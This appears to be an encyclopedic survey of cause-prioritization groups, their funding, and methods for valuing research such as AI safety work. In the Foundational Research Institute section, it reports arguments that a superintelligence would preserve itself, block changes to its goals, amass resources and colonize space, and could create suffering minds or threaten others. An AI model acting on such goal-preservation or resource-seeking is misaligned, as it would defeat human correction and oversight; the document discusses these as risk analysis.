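# Independent cause-prioritization research groups, from the Global Priorities Project to Rethink Priorities

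## Background: comparing causes, and the groups that did it

Cause-prioritization researchers try to work out which of the world's problems a donor should fund first. A donor with $5,000 could buy insecticide-treated bed nets that protect children from malaria, or help pay for a campaign pressing food companies to give up eggs from caged hens, or for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe. Experts in each field can tell the donor which charities do the work well, but they cannot say which field to choose because each field measures success differently.

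Nets are the easiest option to price. In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis puts the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes nets, at $3,000 to $5,000, so a $5,000 gift saves about one person. A cage-free campaign lets hens spend years of their lives outside cages. Suppose, for illustration, that $5,000 buys 50,000 of these hen-years and that a child saved from malaria lives another fifty years. The two gifts are then equal if a hen's year outside a cage is worth a thousandth of a year of human life. Judging whether it is requires a moral weight, which is how much a unit of one being's welfare counts relative to a human's. No experiment can measure this directly, and Davis concedes that the comparison has no uncontroversial empirical answer.

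The AI option changes a probability, so valuing it requires expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives, though it will almost certainly save nobody. About eight billion people are alive now, so research that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in eight billion saves one life in expectation, the same as the nets. If the donor also counts a trillion people who might live later, a cut of roughly one in a trillion is enough. Nobody can observe a change that small, so the donor has to rely on a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

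Companies can all be measured by profit. Coefficient Giving (2025), the large American grantmaker known until that year as Open Philanthropy, lists the lack of such a single metric for charity among the reasons charitable money often misses its best uses. A donor can compare saving a child, getting a hen out of a cage and funding a project with a small chance of success only after deciding which beings count, how much they count, and how to treat long odds. Such a set of moral and empirical commitments is called a worldview. For example, someone who counts only human welfare will score a cage-free campaign at about zero, while someone who gives a hen one hundredth of a human's moral weight may rank it first on the same facts.

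Davis argues that a donor who declines to put numbers on these things still relies on implicit numbers, without examining them. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that writing the numbers down improves the choice. *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014) summarizes an interview in which Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who favours quantification, described its dangers. People can give a factor too much attention because it is in the model, or forget one because it isn't, and become overconfident. Cotton-Barratt thought in 2014 that the best quantified models of long-run effects might still be worse than qualitative argument.

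### Three kinds of prioritization

Most people who do this work belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with given resources. In practice, the movement sorts its options into three broad causes: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide disaster. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a 2025 essay from the research group Rethink Priorities, distinguishes the ways of ranking options that this sorting makes possible.

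Cause prioritization ranks whole problem areas, as when a foundation asks whether global health or AI risk deserves more of its budget. There are far fewer causes than projects, so going through the list of causes can turn up an area that nobody had considered. A donor who compares only specific projects might work through every neglected tropical disease and never get to AI. But a problem can be enormous and still offer little to fund. Global health has proven charities and supply chains for bed nets, while a newer field may lack organizations able to spend the money. According to the essay, arguments at this level also often come down to exchanging intuitions.

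Within-cause prioritization ranks interventions in a single problem area, for example by comparing bed nets with malaria vaccines. Researchers can use the same measure throughout, run trials and build expertise. Nine-tenths of the staff time counted in the essay goes to this kind of work. But a specialist can do it well and find the best option in one area when a different area would have been a better choice.

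Cross-cause prioritization ranks specific interventions across problem areas, for instance comparing a bed net distribution with a particular cage-free campaign. It can identify a project that serves two causes at once, such as a pandemic-prevention scheme that also lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential). However, it requires making every awkward assumption from the donor's problem above again for each pair of projects.

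Cotton-Barratt told Grace that the term "cause prioritization" misleads people, some of whom think it is about causation, and sometimes spoke of "intervention areas" instead.

At every level, marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, can differ from the average for dollars already spent. For example, a net charity might have spent $10 million and saved 2,500 lives, an average of $4,000 each. If it has already covered the districts with the most malaria, its next million might save only 100 people, at $10,000 each. The donor should care about the $10,000 figure. The higher cost per life reflects diminishing returns, the fall in marginal cost-effectiveness as an option receives more money.

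### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors who compare causes usually start by asking how big a problem is, how far extra effort would help, and how little others are doing about it. Coefficient Giving uses these three criteria, under the names importance, tractability and neglectedness, as proxies for cost-effectiveness. They can be more than a checklist. Written as ratios, they multiply to the quantity the donor wants:

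- **Importance** = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Tractability** = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product, "share of the problem solved" stands once below the line and once above it, and so does "percentage increase in resources". Both cancel:

**importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar**

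Lead poisoning is a convenient example because Coefficient Giving publishes figures for it. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, so solving one percent of the problem would prevent 10,000 deaths a year. Before Coefficient Giving and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on the problem. At the lower figure, $100,000 is a one percent increase. The middle ratio, the share of the problem that one percent more money would solve, is hard to estimate. If that share is 0.01 percent, $100,000 prevents 100 deaths at $1,000 each, which is well below the cost per death prevented with nets. If it is 0.001 percent, each death prevented costs $10,000, which is more than with nets.

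So the verdict depends on tractability, the number that is hardest to know. Coefficient Giving cites some evidence from Bangladesh, where the food safety authority acted after a 2019 study found lead in turmeric. A follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. That is impressive, but it concerns one source of lead in one country, and using it to estimate the "share solved per extra percent of resources" for the whole world takes a lot of guessing.

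People also go wrong when they read the ratios separately. Lead received less than one percent of the funding that went to malaria or tuberculosis, so on neglectedness alone, lead scores more than a hundred times higher. But nets still save a life for every few thousand dollars spent, so a given percentage increase in funding must solve a much larger share of the malaria problem than either guess above allows for lead. Definitions must also stay the same across the ratios. If "the problem" means lead from all sources in the first ratio and lead in spices in the second, the terms don't cancel. The same is true if "resources" includes government spending in one ratio but not in another.

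The formula already accounts for diminishing returns. Each extra dollar is a smaller percentage of a bigger budget, so neglectedness falls as money comes in. If tractability stays constant, every doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. Real problems may not follow this pattern.

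The formula cannot supply the common unit that the donor lacked at the start. Its importance ratio includes "good done" without defining it, so anyone using the formula must still decide how to weigh lives, hen-years and future people against one another. Davis objects separately that the three criteria give only a rough assessment of a broad area. Donors give to individual projects, and a cause can score well on all three criteria while containing projects that achieve nothing or do harm.

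### The groups

For a long time, very few people compared causes as a job. An early profile of the field, 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, counted three major organizations with annual budgets under $2 million, compared with hundreds of billions of dollars of philanthropy and government aid. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, acknowledged a possible bias because its parent charity did such research. Economists had much of the relevant knowledge, but Cotton-Barratt thought they tended not to use it to rank causes. Foundations mostly picked an area first and then sometimes looked for value within it. The Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that gathers economists' cost-benefit estimates, did rank across problems. Cotton-Barratt admired its work but thought its method was weak on speculative projects and its advice was aimed more at global policy than at donors.

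Six organizations took up the work, or parts of it, from outside the universities.

| Group | Beginning | Founders | Parent body | Later name | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2011, as GiveWell Labs; independent since June 2017 | Holden Karnofsky, Cari Tuna, Dustin Moskovitz | GiveWell, in partnership with Good Ventures | Coefficient Giving (November 2025) | Active; over $1 billion directed in 2025 |
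| Foundational Research Institute | July 2013 | Brian Tomasik, with volunteers | Effective Altruism Foundation and its Swiss predecessors | Center on Long-Term Risk (March 2020) | Active; a separate UK charity since the end of 2021 |
| Global Priorities Project | 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism, with the Future of Humanity Institute | The same two bodies | None | Closed in 2016 |
| Founders Pledge | 2015; pledges from March | David Goldberg, Dafna Bonas, Damian Kimmelman | Founders Forum for Good | None | Active; over 70 staff |
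| Charity Entrepreneurship | 2018, after a research project in 2016 | Joey Savoie, Karolina Sarek | Charity Science Foundation of Canada | Ambitious Impact (February 2024) | Active; a UK charity since September 2021 |
| Rethink Priorities | January 2018 | Marcus A. Davis, Peter Hurford (now Wildeford) | Rethink Charity | None | Active; core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 |

The starting dates of several of these groups are less clear than a table can show. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik, then still at Microsoft, opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name the new body. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* reports that volunteers did all the work in 2013 and that expenses in 2014 were $28,422. The Global Priorities Project was scarcely bigger, with about one and a half full-time people in March 2014. Cotton-Barratt, its lead researcher,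 told Grace that lack of money was holding it back. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* dates the project's end to 2016, when its work passed to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, and to an in-house research team.

Founders Pledge began by collecting pledges from entrepreneurs, who commit to giving at least 2% of their personal proceeds to charity when they sell their companies. In 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015), Goldberg explained that 230 pledges were worth $64 million by November 2015. Only five of the members had heard of effective altruism before joining. Founders Pledge reports that in 2025 it moved $196 million to the projects its researchers recommend.

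Charity Entrepreneurship and Rethink Priorities both grew out of a small team that included Savoie, Davis and Hurford. Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021) describes how the team spent six months looking for a good charity to found, then started one that sends vaccination reminders to parents in India. Savoie later found a co-founder, Sarek, and made charity-founding a permanent programme. Davis and Hurford went into research. In *Announcing Rethink Priorities* (Hurford and Davis, 2018), they promised to shut the new group down if it had no discernible impact within its first year.

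The three groups changed their names for different reasons. The Foundational Research Institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk after moving to London and narrowing its work to s-risks, which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) adds that the old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for so small a group. Charity Entrepreneurship became Ambitious Impact because Savoie and Sarek wanted a name that would also cover new courses for grantmakers and researchers, as Joey and Sarek (2024) explained in *Ambitious Impact (AIM)*. The registered charity is still Charity Entrepreneurship, and its accounts list Ambitious Impact as a secondary trading name (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2025). Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving because it had begun to advise many donors. For the previous decade it had worked mainly for one couple, Tuna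 and the Facebook co-founder Moskovitz, who give through their foundation Good Ventures.

These groups are "independent" in the sense that they are outside the universities, unlike bodies such as the Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in January 2018. The Global Priorities Project was a borderline case, since the Future of Humanity Institute employed some of the people who did its work.

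These groups are less clearly independent of their funders, and several have received large sums from Open Philanthropy. Ambitious Impact had received nearly $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and over $1 million from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact*. Founders Pledge received a grant of $1.5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*. The Center on Long-Term Risk names Open Philanthropy among its institutional donors, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given it over $1.2 million by June 2022 according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025) report in *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* that most of Rethink Priorities' money is tied to particular projects or causes, and Open Philanthropy offered to match up to $400,000 of unrestricted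 gifts to its global health work. The Global Priorities Institute also began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy.

Much of the field therefore relies on one funder, whose money comes mostly from one fortune, although other donors supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. A group whose research implied that Coefficient Giving had the wrong priorities would often be criticizing its own funder. This is a reason to examine how each group reaches its numbers, though it is not evidence that any funder has distorted a finding. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, limits its dependence by capping support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017).

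## The Global Priorities Project: valuing research on problems of unknown difficulty

When Cotton-Barratt described the Global Priorities Project to Grace in March 2014, he expected to experiment for a while and keep whatever worked. His intended audiences were policymakers and philanthropists. He planned to split the project's time about evenly between advising on particular problems and improving methods for comparing them, perhaps leaning towards methods. The staff had already moved some effort away from policy to try other things. Cotton-Barratt thought much of the project's value might come from methods that later researchers could build on.

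The Global Priorities Project's main method grew out of a policy brief on dangerous new technologies. Drafting it led the staff to ask how to value research when nobody knows what a solution would cost. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but a planner can estimate the cost. In 2014, nobody could estimate the cost of developing an economical fusion reactor, or a precise description of human values that a machine could follow. Governments and donors still have to choose how much to spend on such problems.

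### The chance that the next dollar solves the problem

Cotton-Barratt, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), begins with the simplifying assumption that every problem has a difficulty, defined as the total spending needed to solve it completely, and that spending less achieves nothing. He has in mind problems that need solving only once, such as proving a theorem or changing a law. Distributing bed nets is different, because workers repeat a task whose cost they know.

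Because the difficulty is unknown, Cotton-Barratt next assigns probabilities to it. His rough test for deep ignorance is whether someone would give no tenfold range of difficulty a probability above 30%. Someone that unsure has little reason to think a solution is much more likely to cost between $10 million and $100 million than between $100 million and $1 billion. He therefore spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range is equally likely.

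Let z be the money already spent without success, y some much larger total, and p the probability of a solution before spending reaches y. The chance of a solution by the time spending reaches an amount w between z and y is then p times the fraction of the scale covered:

**chance of success by w = p × ln(w/z) ÷ ln(y/z)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If z = $10 million, y = $1 billion and p = 0.5, raising total spending to $100 million covers one of the two tenfold steps from z to y, which gives a 25% chance of success.

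The chance for a single extra dollar is the slope of this curve at the starting point. The slope of ln(w/z) is 1/w, which equals 1/z when w = z, so:

**chance that the next dollar solves the problem = p ÷ (z × ln(y/z))**

With the same numbers, y/z is 100 and ln(100) is about 4.6. Multiplying by z gives $46 million, and dividing 0.5 by 46 million gives a chance of about 1.1 in 100 million per dollar. A grant of $100,000 therefore has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of solving the problem. Another $10 million, which doubles the total, has a 7.5% chance, rather than 11%, because each dollar adds less than the one before. Judged from the start, the next doubling also adds 7.5 percentage points, since every doubling adds the same amount when tractability is constant.

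The table changes one thing at a time in this example.

| Case | Chances in 100 million that the next dollar solves the problem |
|---|---|
| Starting case: z = $10 million, y = $1 billion, p = 0.5, even spread | 1.1 |
| y = $100 billion | 0.54 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| z = $100 million, after the first $100 million has failed | 0.14 |
| Nine-tenths of p lies above $100 million | 0.22 |
| Nine-tenths of p lies below $100 million | 2.0 |
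| Pareto distribution with a 50% chance of success by $1 billion | 1.5 |

The total y is mostly guesswork, but multiplying it by a hundred only halves the answer, because y is inside a logarithm. In a follow-up paper of December 2014, Cotton-Barratt called this fortunate for anyone estimating cost-effectiveness. The logarithm does not reduce the effect of errors in the probability p. If a problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual-motion machine, p is tiny and so is the value of working on it.

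The fourth case shows what failure teaches. The chance per dollar falls by a factor of about 7.5 after a tenfold rise in spending. It would fall by the full factor of ten if the failure of the first $100 million didn't also rule out the easier possibilities and make the remaining ones more likely. (In this case p drops from one half to one third.)

Cotton-Barratt points out that the even spread cannot be exactly right, since a curve that is flat everywhere isn't a probability distribution. In the example he draws, it stays within about a factor of two of a smooth curve over the central range. The two lopsided cases in the table test the assumption more severely, and they differ by a factor of nine. He gives reasons why a real problem might be lopsided. If any solution includes a large routine task, low difficulties are impossible and the probability bunches just above the cost of that task.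 If people already know a slow, expensive method, the probability spikes at that method's cost.

Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier proposed a Pareto distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. This curve, which follows from knowing nothing about a problem's scale, gives a result close to that of the even spread, so the exact shape matters little as long as the first few doublings of spending have a fair chance of success. If they don't, the formula can be badly wrong, and Cotton-Barratt adds a correction factor for such cases. His example is sending people to other stars, which certainly won't happen soon, however uncertain its eventual cost.

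This analysis treats money as one undivided resource applied to a single problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a solver who must also think up approaches, without knowing which are any good, and divide a fixed amount of effort among them. A research field also has many problems. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field will still show roughly logarithmic returns if its problems vary widely in difficulty, the harder ones are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

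He tested this on an imaginary field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units should halve the value of the next unit. In the simulation, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the field was running out of problems and the remaining ones got more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The approximation is worst near the beginning and end of a field, so it is less reliable for AI safety, which had barely begun as a field in 2014.

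### From a chance of success to a value

A chance of solving fusion is worth less than it looks, because somebody will probably solve fusion eventually anyway. In the December paper, Cotton-Barratt therefore counts mainly the benefit of getting the solution sooner. If the world spends R dollars a year on a problem, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. Assuming that funding grows at a steady rate and doesn't react to the donor's gift, he arrives at a formula for quick estimates:

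**value per dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))**

B is the benefit of having the solution for one year. For fusion, he guessed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total world spending reached a hundred times its level so far. That comes to $22 of benefit for every dollar spent. He took this as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better-researched numbers.

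The formula's three factors, B, p ÷ ln(y/z) and 1/R, correspond to the three parts of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and he counted the match as some evidence that it is robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because the neglectedness term follows from the logarithm he assumed at the start, and a different assumption about difficulty could have produced a different term.

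His colleague Max Dalton applied the method to vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases. Cotton-Barratt (2014) writes in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* that Dalton's estimates suggested well-targeted research could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes open to donors. The project was meant for this kind of comparison, between a speculative option and a proven one in the same units.

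### AI safety as a small field

Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, put worldwide spending on AI safety at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, with fewer than 100 people working directly on the problem. A reasonable illustrative figure for total past spending is therefore $10 million. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, which is within the 1–10% range that 80,000 Hours then gave for a serious catastrophe, and that solving the safety problem would remove the danger. With p = 0.5 and y = $1 billion, the next dollar would save about four lives in expectation, whereas bed nets save one life for every $3,000 to $5,000.

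A result that lopsided should make a donor suspicious of the inputs. Nobody had evidence that a billion dollars would give an even chance of making AI safe. Those inputs imply that doubling the money spent removes 7.5% of the risk, while 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling the effort would remove about 1%. Wiblin also reports an objection that future AI might work so differently from current systems that early research would become obsolete. If so, the first few doublings have little chance of success, and the assumption that the chance is spread evenly across doublings fails for the ones that give the small field its advantage.

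Using only the money spent so far is a subtler mistake. Fusion will be useful whenever it comes, but a way to make AI safe is needed before dangerous AI arrives. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) therefore divides by all the resources the problem will receive before the deadline. If donors were going to spend $500 million by then anyway, an extra dollar in the example would have about 1 chance in 5 billion of making the difference, a fiftieth of the earlier figure. The cost per life would then be about $12, still far cheaper than nets, but this fiftyfold change comes from counting future spending, not from any change in beliefs about AI.

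Cotton-Barratt used this point to ask which future AI safety researchers should prepare for. He compared "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level AI within twenty years, with "AI later", meaning in the fifty years after that. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates of three ratios:

- **Likelihood.** The median of eight estimates made AI soon 0.22 times as likely as AI later.
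- **Relevance.** People can see more clearly what will help in the near future. The median of five estimates made present work 1.5 times as relevant to AI soon.
- **Crowding.** The median of five estimates was that the later problem would receive ten times as many resources in total.

Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at AI soon would be about three times as valuable as one aimed at AI later. This assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work. In a second model, present work makes the field permanently larger, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on AI later about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that researchers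 should pay more attention to AI soon.

The qualifier "weakly" is justified, because the first model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. Both models produce ratios between two kinds of AI work, so a donor cannot use them to decide whether to fund either kind instead of malaria nets.

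The project came closer to an absolute figure with an online calculator, which Cotton-Barratt and a collaborator introduced in a forum post, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. The calculator estimated the probability that one person joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. Users entered the total existential risk from advanced AI, the size of the research community by the time such AI arrives, and the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert. The post gives no estimate of its own, and its authors expected answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude.

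Suppose a user enters a 5% risk, a community of 1,000 people, and a 10% share of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert. With logarithmic returns, one more person is about 0.0014 of a doubling, so that person's chance of averting catastrophe is 5% × 10% × 0.0014, or about 1 in 140,000. The authors offered 1 in 10 billion as a benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so this is roughly one person's equal share of influence over the future, and a career that scores much lower probably wastes that share. The example exceeds the benchmark by a factor of about 70,000. But the benchmark is low for people who can choose a research career, since they usually have far more than an equal share of influence and could use it elsewhere.

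One reader of the post complained that it replaced one confusing probability with two others. Another thought that early researchers would matter more than the eventual size of the field suggested. The authors agreed with the second reader that something was missing, but guessed that it changed the answer by less than a factor of ten.

Cotton-Barratt also won a $119,670 grant to model the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work more thoroughly, with parameters drawn from existing forecasts, expert opinion and the record of past predictions (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). By September 2016, Cotton-Barratt had informal models of the likely parameters, and Dalton had built a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on a safety problem. Dalton's model worked best for technical research, because the effects of strategy research were harder to quantify.

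The most important parameter is still a guess. A more recent calculator, described in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, also assumes that each doubling of research reduces risk by a fixed percentage, and its maker concedes that nobody has measured that percentage. The field has grown, though, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts the number of people working on the most important AI risks at a few thousand. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer now adds less than a twentieth of what one added in 2017.

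### Three reports on catastrophic risk

*Unprecedented Technological Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute brief that prompted the method, appeared in September 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Niel Bowerman wrote it for the project with five colleagues from Oxford and Cambridge, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. It covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AI that can think and plan in every area that humans can).

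For AI, the authors relied on surveys of leading researchers, who gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50% chance that it would by 2050. The researchers thought very good outcomes most likely but put the chance of an extremely bad one at 7%. The authors also warned that AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all others, or do great damage by accident while pursuing a task.

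They valued protection against technological catastrophe at $200 billion or more a year. World output was then $70 trillion a year, which at a 3% discount rate makes all future output worth over $2,000 trillion. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at over 10%, or about 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroys a tenth of the total value, the expected loss is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, but a government setting a budget also needs to know how much risk a given sum would remove, which the authors did not estimate.

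Their recommendations cover all four technologies together. The authors wanted governments to pay scientists to report on the dangers of their own fields, add these risks to national risk registers, commission a major independent review, and give scientists an anonymous way to report safety concerns. They also wanted institutes doing dangerous research to carry insurance against catastrophic accidents.

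In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) widened the subject to include natural as well as man-made disasters. They tried to show how the risks relate to one another, what can reduce them and who should act. They included AI, but according to press coverage summarized in Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, they ranked extreme climate change and nuclear war far above the other causes.

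Journalists mostly noticed a single number. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an e-mail from a risk-communication specialist to a reporter, traces what happened. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction to help decide how much weight to give future generations. The project wrote that the review had "suggested" this chance. In a full-page pull-quote, it called the figure an estimate and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

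*The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison on 29 April 2016. Five days later, in *Fortune*, Geier (2016), *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, repeated it as the Stern Review's view. Geier also converted a 1 in 120 lifetime risk of dying in a crash to 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%. Slashdot's summary compounded the annual figure to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. BioEdge attributed the conclusion to the Oxford experts' own calculations.

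A critic on Tumblr then pointed out where the number had come from. By 10 May, the project had published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it, and *The Atlantic* had rewritten its article and added a correction, which misstated the figure as .01 instead of .001.

The person who wrote the e-mail thought the mistake did little harm to the project's argument that people guard against unlikely car crashes and should guard against unlikely catastrophes too. That is true of the general argument, but the comparison depended entirely on the assumed number. If the annual chance of extinction were 0.01%, the two risks would be about equal. Cotton-Barratt had warned Grace two years earlier that people trust numbers too readily, and his own team's comparison was an example of this.

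Finland's foreign ministry paid for the last of the three reports, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017). Its section on AI cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75% chance that superintelligence, a system better than people at every relevant intellectual task, would follow within thirty years. This time the report advises scepticism, because the sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative, and expert opinion on such questions is unreliable. It says superintelligence could upset the balance between states, speed up other dangerous technologies, or cause grave harm because nobody had solved the technical problem of controlling it.

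Workshops in Oxford and Helsinki had produced more than 100 proposals, and the authors chose three with help from over 50 researchers and policymakers. They recommended international rules for research on geoengineering, international exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general, possibly including a United Nations office. None of the three is specific to AI, although AI safety had looked very promising in the project's calculations for donors. The authors discussed each proposal's likely impact and how easy it would be to make progress on it. AI safety may lack its own recommendation because a foreign ministry can negotiate over geoengineering more readily than it can help with an unsolved problem in computer science.

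### The end of the project

By the time that report came out, the project had closed. Cotton-Barratt became director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the two organizations that took over the project's work. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes how he, Dalton and Farquhar kept working on priorities within AI safety.

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which has since closed, opened too late to take over the project's work directly, but it did take up the aim of making cause prioritization academically respectable. Cotton-Barratt had told Grace in 2014 that this might be valuable, partly because many of the people able to do this research would rather work at a university.

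## The Foundational Research Institute: from reducing suffering to AI

Whereas the Global Priorities Project looked for methods that donors could use whatever they valued, the Foundational Research Institute started from one value, reducing suffering, and tried to work out what followed from it. In *Our Mission*, Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the institute, included the suffering of people, animals and any future artificial minds. He also valued happiness, but thought that large amounts of it could not easily outweigh extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression.

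The institute's essays from these years follow a chain of four steps:

1. Take the reduction of suffering as the main aim.
2. Ask where most future suffering could arise.
3. Look for something that shapes many of those futures and that people can influence now.
4. Choose work that holds up under different moral and factual assumptions, and that people with other values can accept.

Gloor thought the search might end one day. If the institute became confident that more research wouldn't change its conclusions, it would stop and spend its remaining money on whatever it had recommended.

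### Why the chain led to AI

People care more about animals than they did in the Middle Ages, yet they harm far more of them, because technology made intensive farming cheap. Gloor took this as a warning that suffering can grow enormously without anyone wanting it to. Space colonization could repeat the pattern on a much larger scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them lived in misery, that would be ten trillion minds, roughly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

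Nobody can forecast such a future in detail, but in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Gloor argues that altruists don't need to if they can find a decision-maker that will stay powerful and keep reacting to events. The US Constitution has done this for over two centuries. A superintelligence could do it for millions of years, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI pursuing it survives and stops others from changing the goal. More resources also help with almost any goal, so the AI would probably colonize space. Gloor concludes that AI offers both the longest-lasting influence and the highest stakes, whereas good work in a world without it would "dilute" as societies changed.

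Gloor put the chance that machines would surpass human intelligence this century above 15%, even on highly conservative assumptions, which looks cautious ten years later. If, for illustration, such futures contain a million times as much suffering as others, a 15% chance makes work on AI futures the better choice as long as it is at least about 1/176,000 as effective at removing a given share of the suffering as work on other futures. Gloor doesn't estimate how effective the work would be.

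Tomasik was less sure that this influence would last. In an essay on compromise, he doubted that complex, learning AI systems could reliably keep the same goals for billions of years, and he thought that values in distant galaxies might diverge. If so, influence over an AI's first goals will weaken too, though perhaps more slowly than a constitution's influence does.

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways in which a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale:

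- **Suffering subroutines.** The AI might build worker programs that feel something like pain. Evolution gave animals pain because it steers behaviour well, and an AI indifferent to suffering could use it for the same reason.
- **Mind crime.** The AI might simulate conscious people, or whole evolutionary histories, to learn from them. It might also create minds in order to threaten another agent that cares about them.
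- **Flawed realization.** The AI might have nearly human values with one bad error. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, and an AI that learned its values from such people could put propriety above pain.

A well-designed superintelligence could also prevent suffering that competition would otherwise cause. For example, if anxious minds turned out to be the most productive workers, companies that used them would drive out their competitors, and a sufficiently powerful AI could stop this. The institute was therefore unsure at first whether AI safety work would reduce or increase suffering overall. Gloor (2016) concluded in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that this question was too broad and that the institute should look for the parts of AI safety that reduce suffering most.

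### Extinction and the worst outcomes

Sotala and Gloor point out that a future of extreme suffering can be worse than human extinction, just as people judge some conditions worse than death. Most writing on AI risk had treated extinction, which leaves a future with no human value in it, as the worst case. Work to prevent extinction often overlaps with work to prevent extreme suffering, because an AI that shares human values would avoid both.

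They can differ over what Gloor calls "near misses". An AI with a goal unrelated to minds, such as making paperclips, would cause suffering only as a side effect. An AI that tried to fill the universe with happy people, but was wrong about what makes them happy, could fill it with miserable ones. In the example below, an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100, and a good future causes none. The probabilities are invented.

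| Choice | Extinction | Near miss | Good future | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 2% | 48% | 2.5 |
| Fund general AI safety | 40% | 3% | 57% | 3.4 |
| Fund protection against near misses | 50% | 1% | 49% | 1.5 |

A donor who wants to prevent extinction should fund general safety work, while one who wants to prevent the worst outcomes should fund protection against near misses. But if near misses cause less than five times as much suffering as an uncontrolled AI, both donors should fund general safety work. Rethink Priorities later built models that give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

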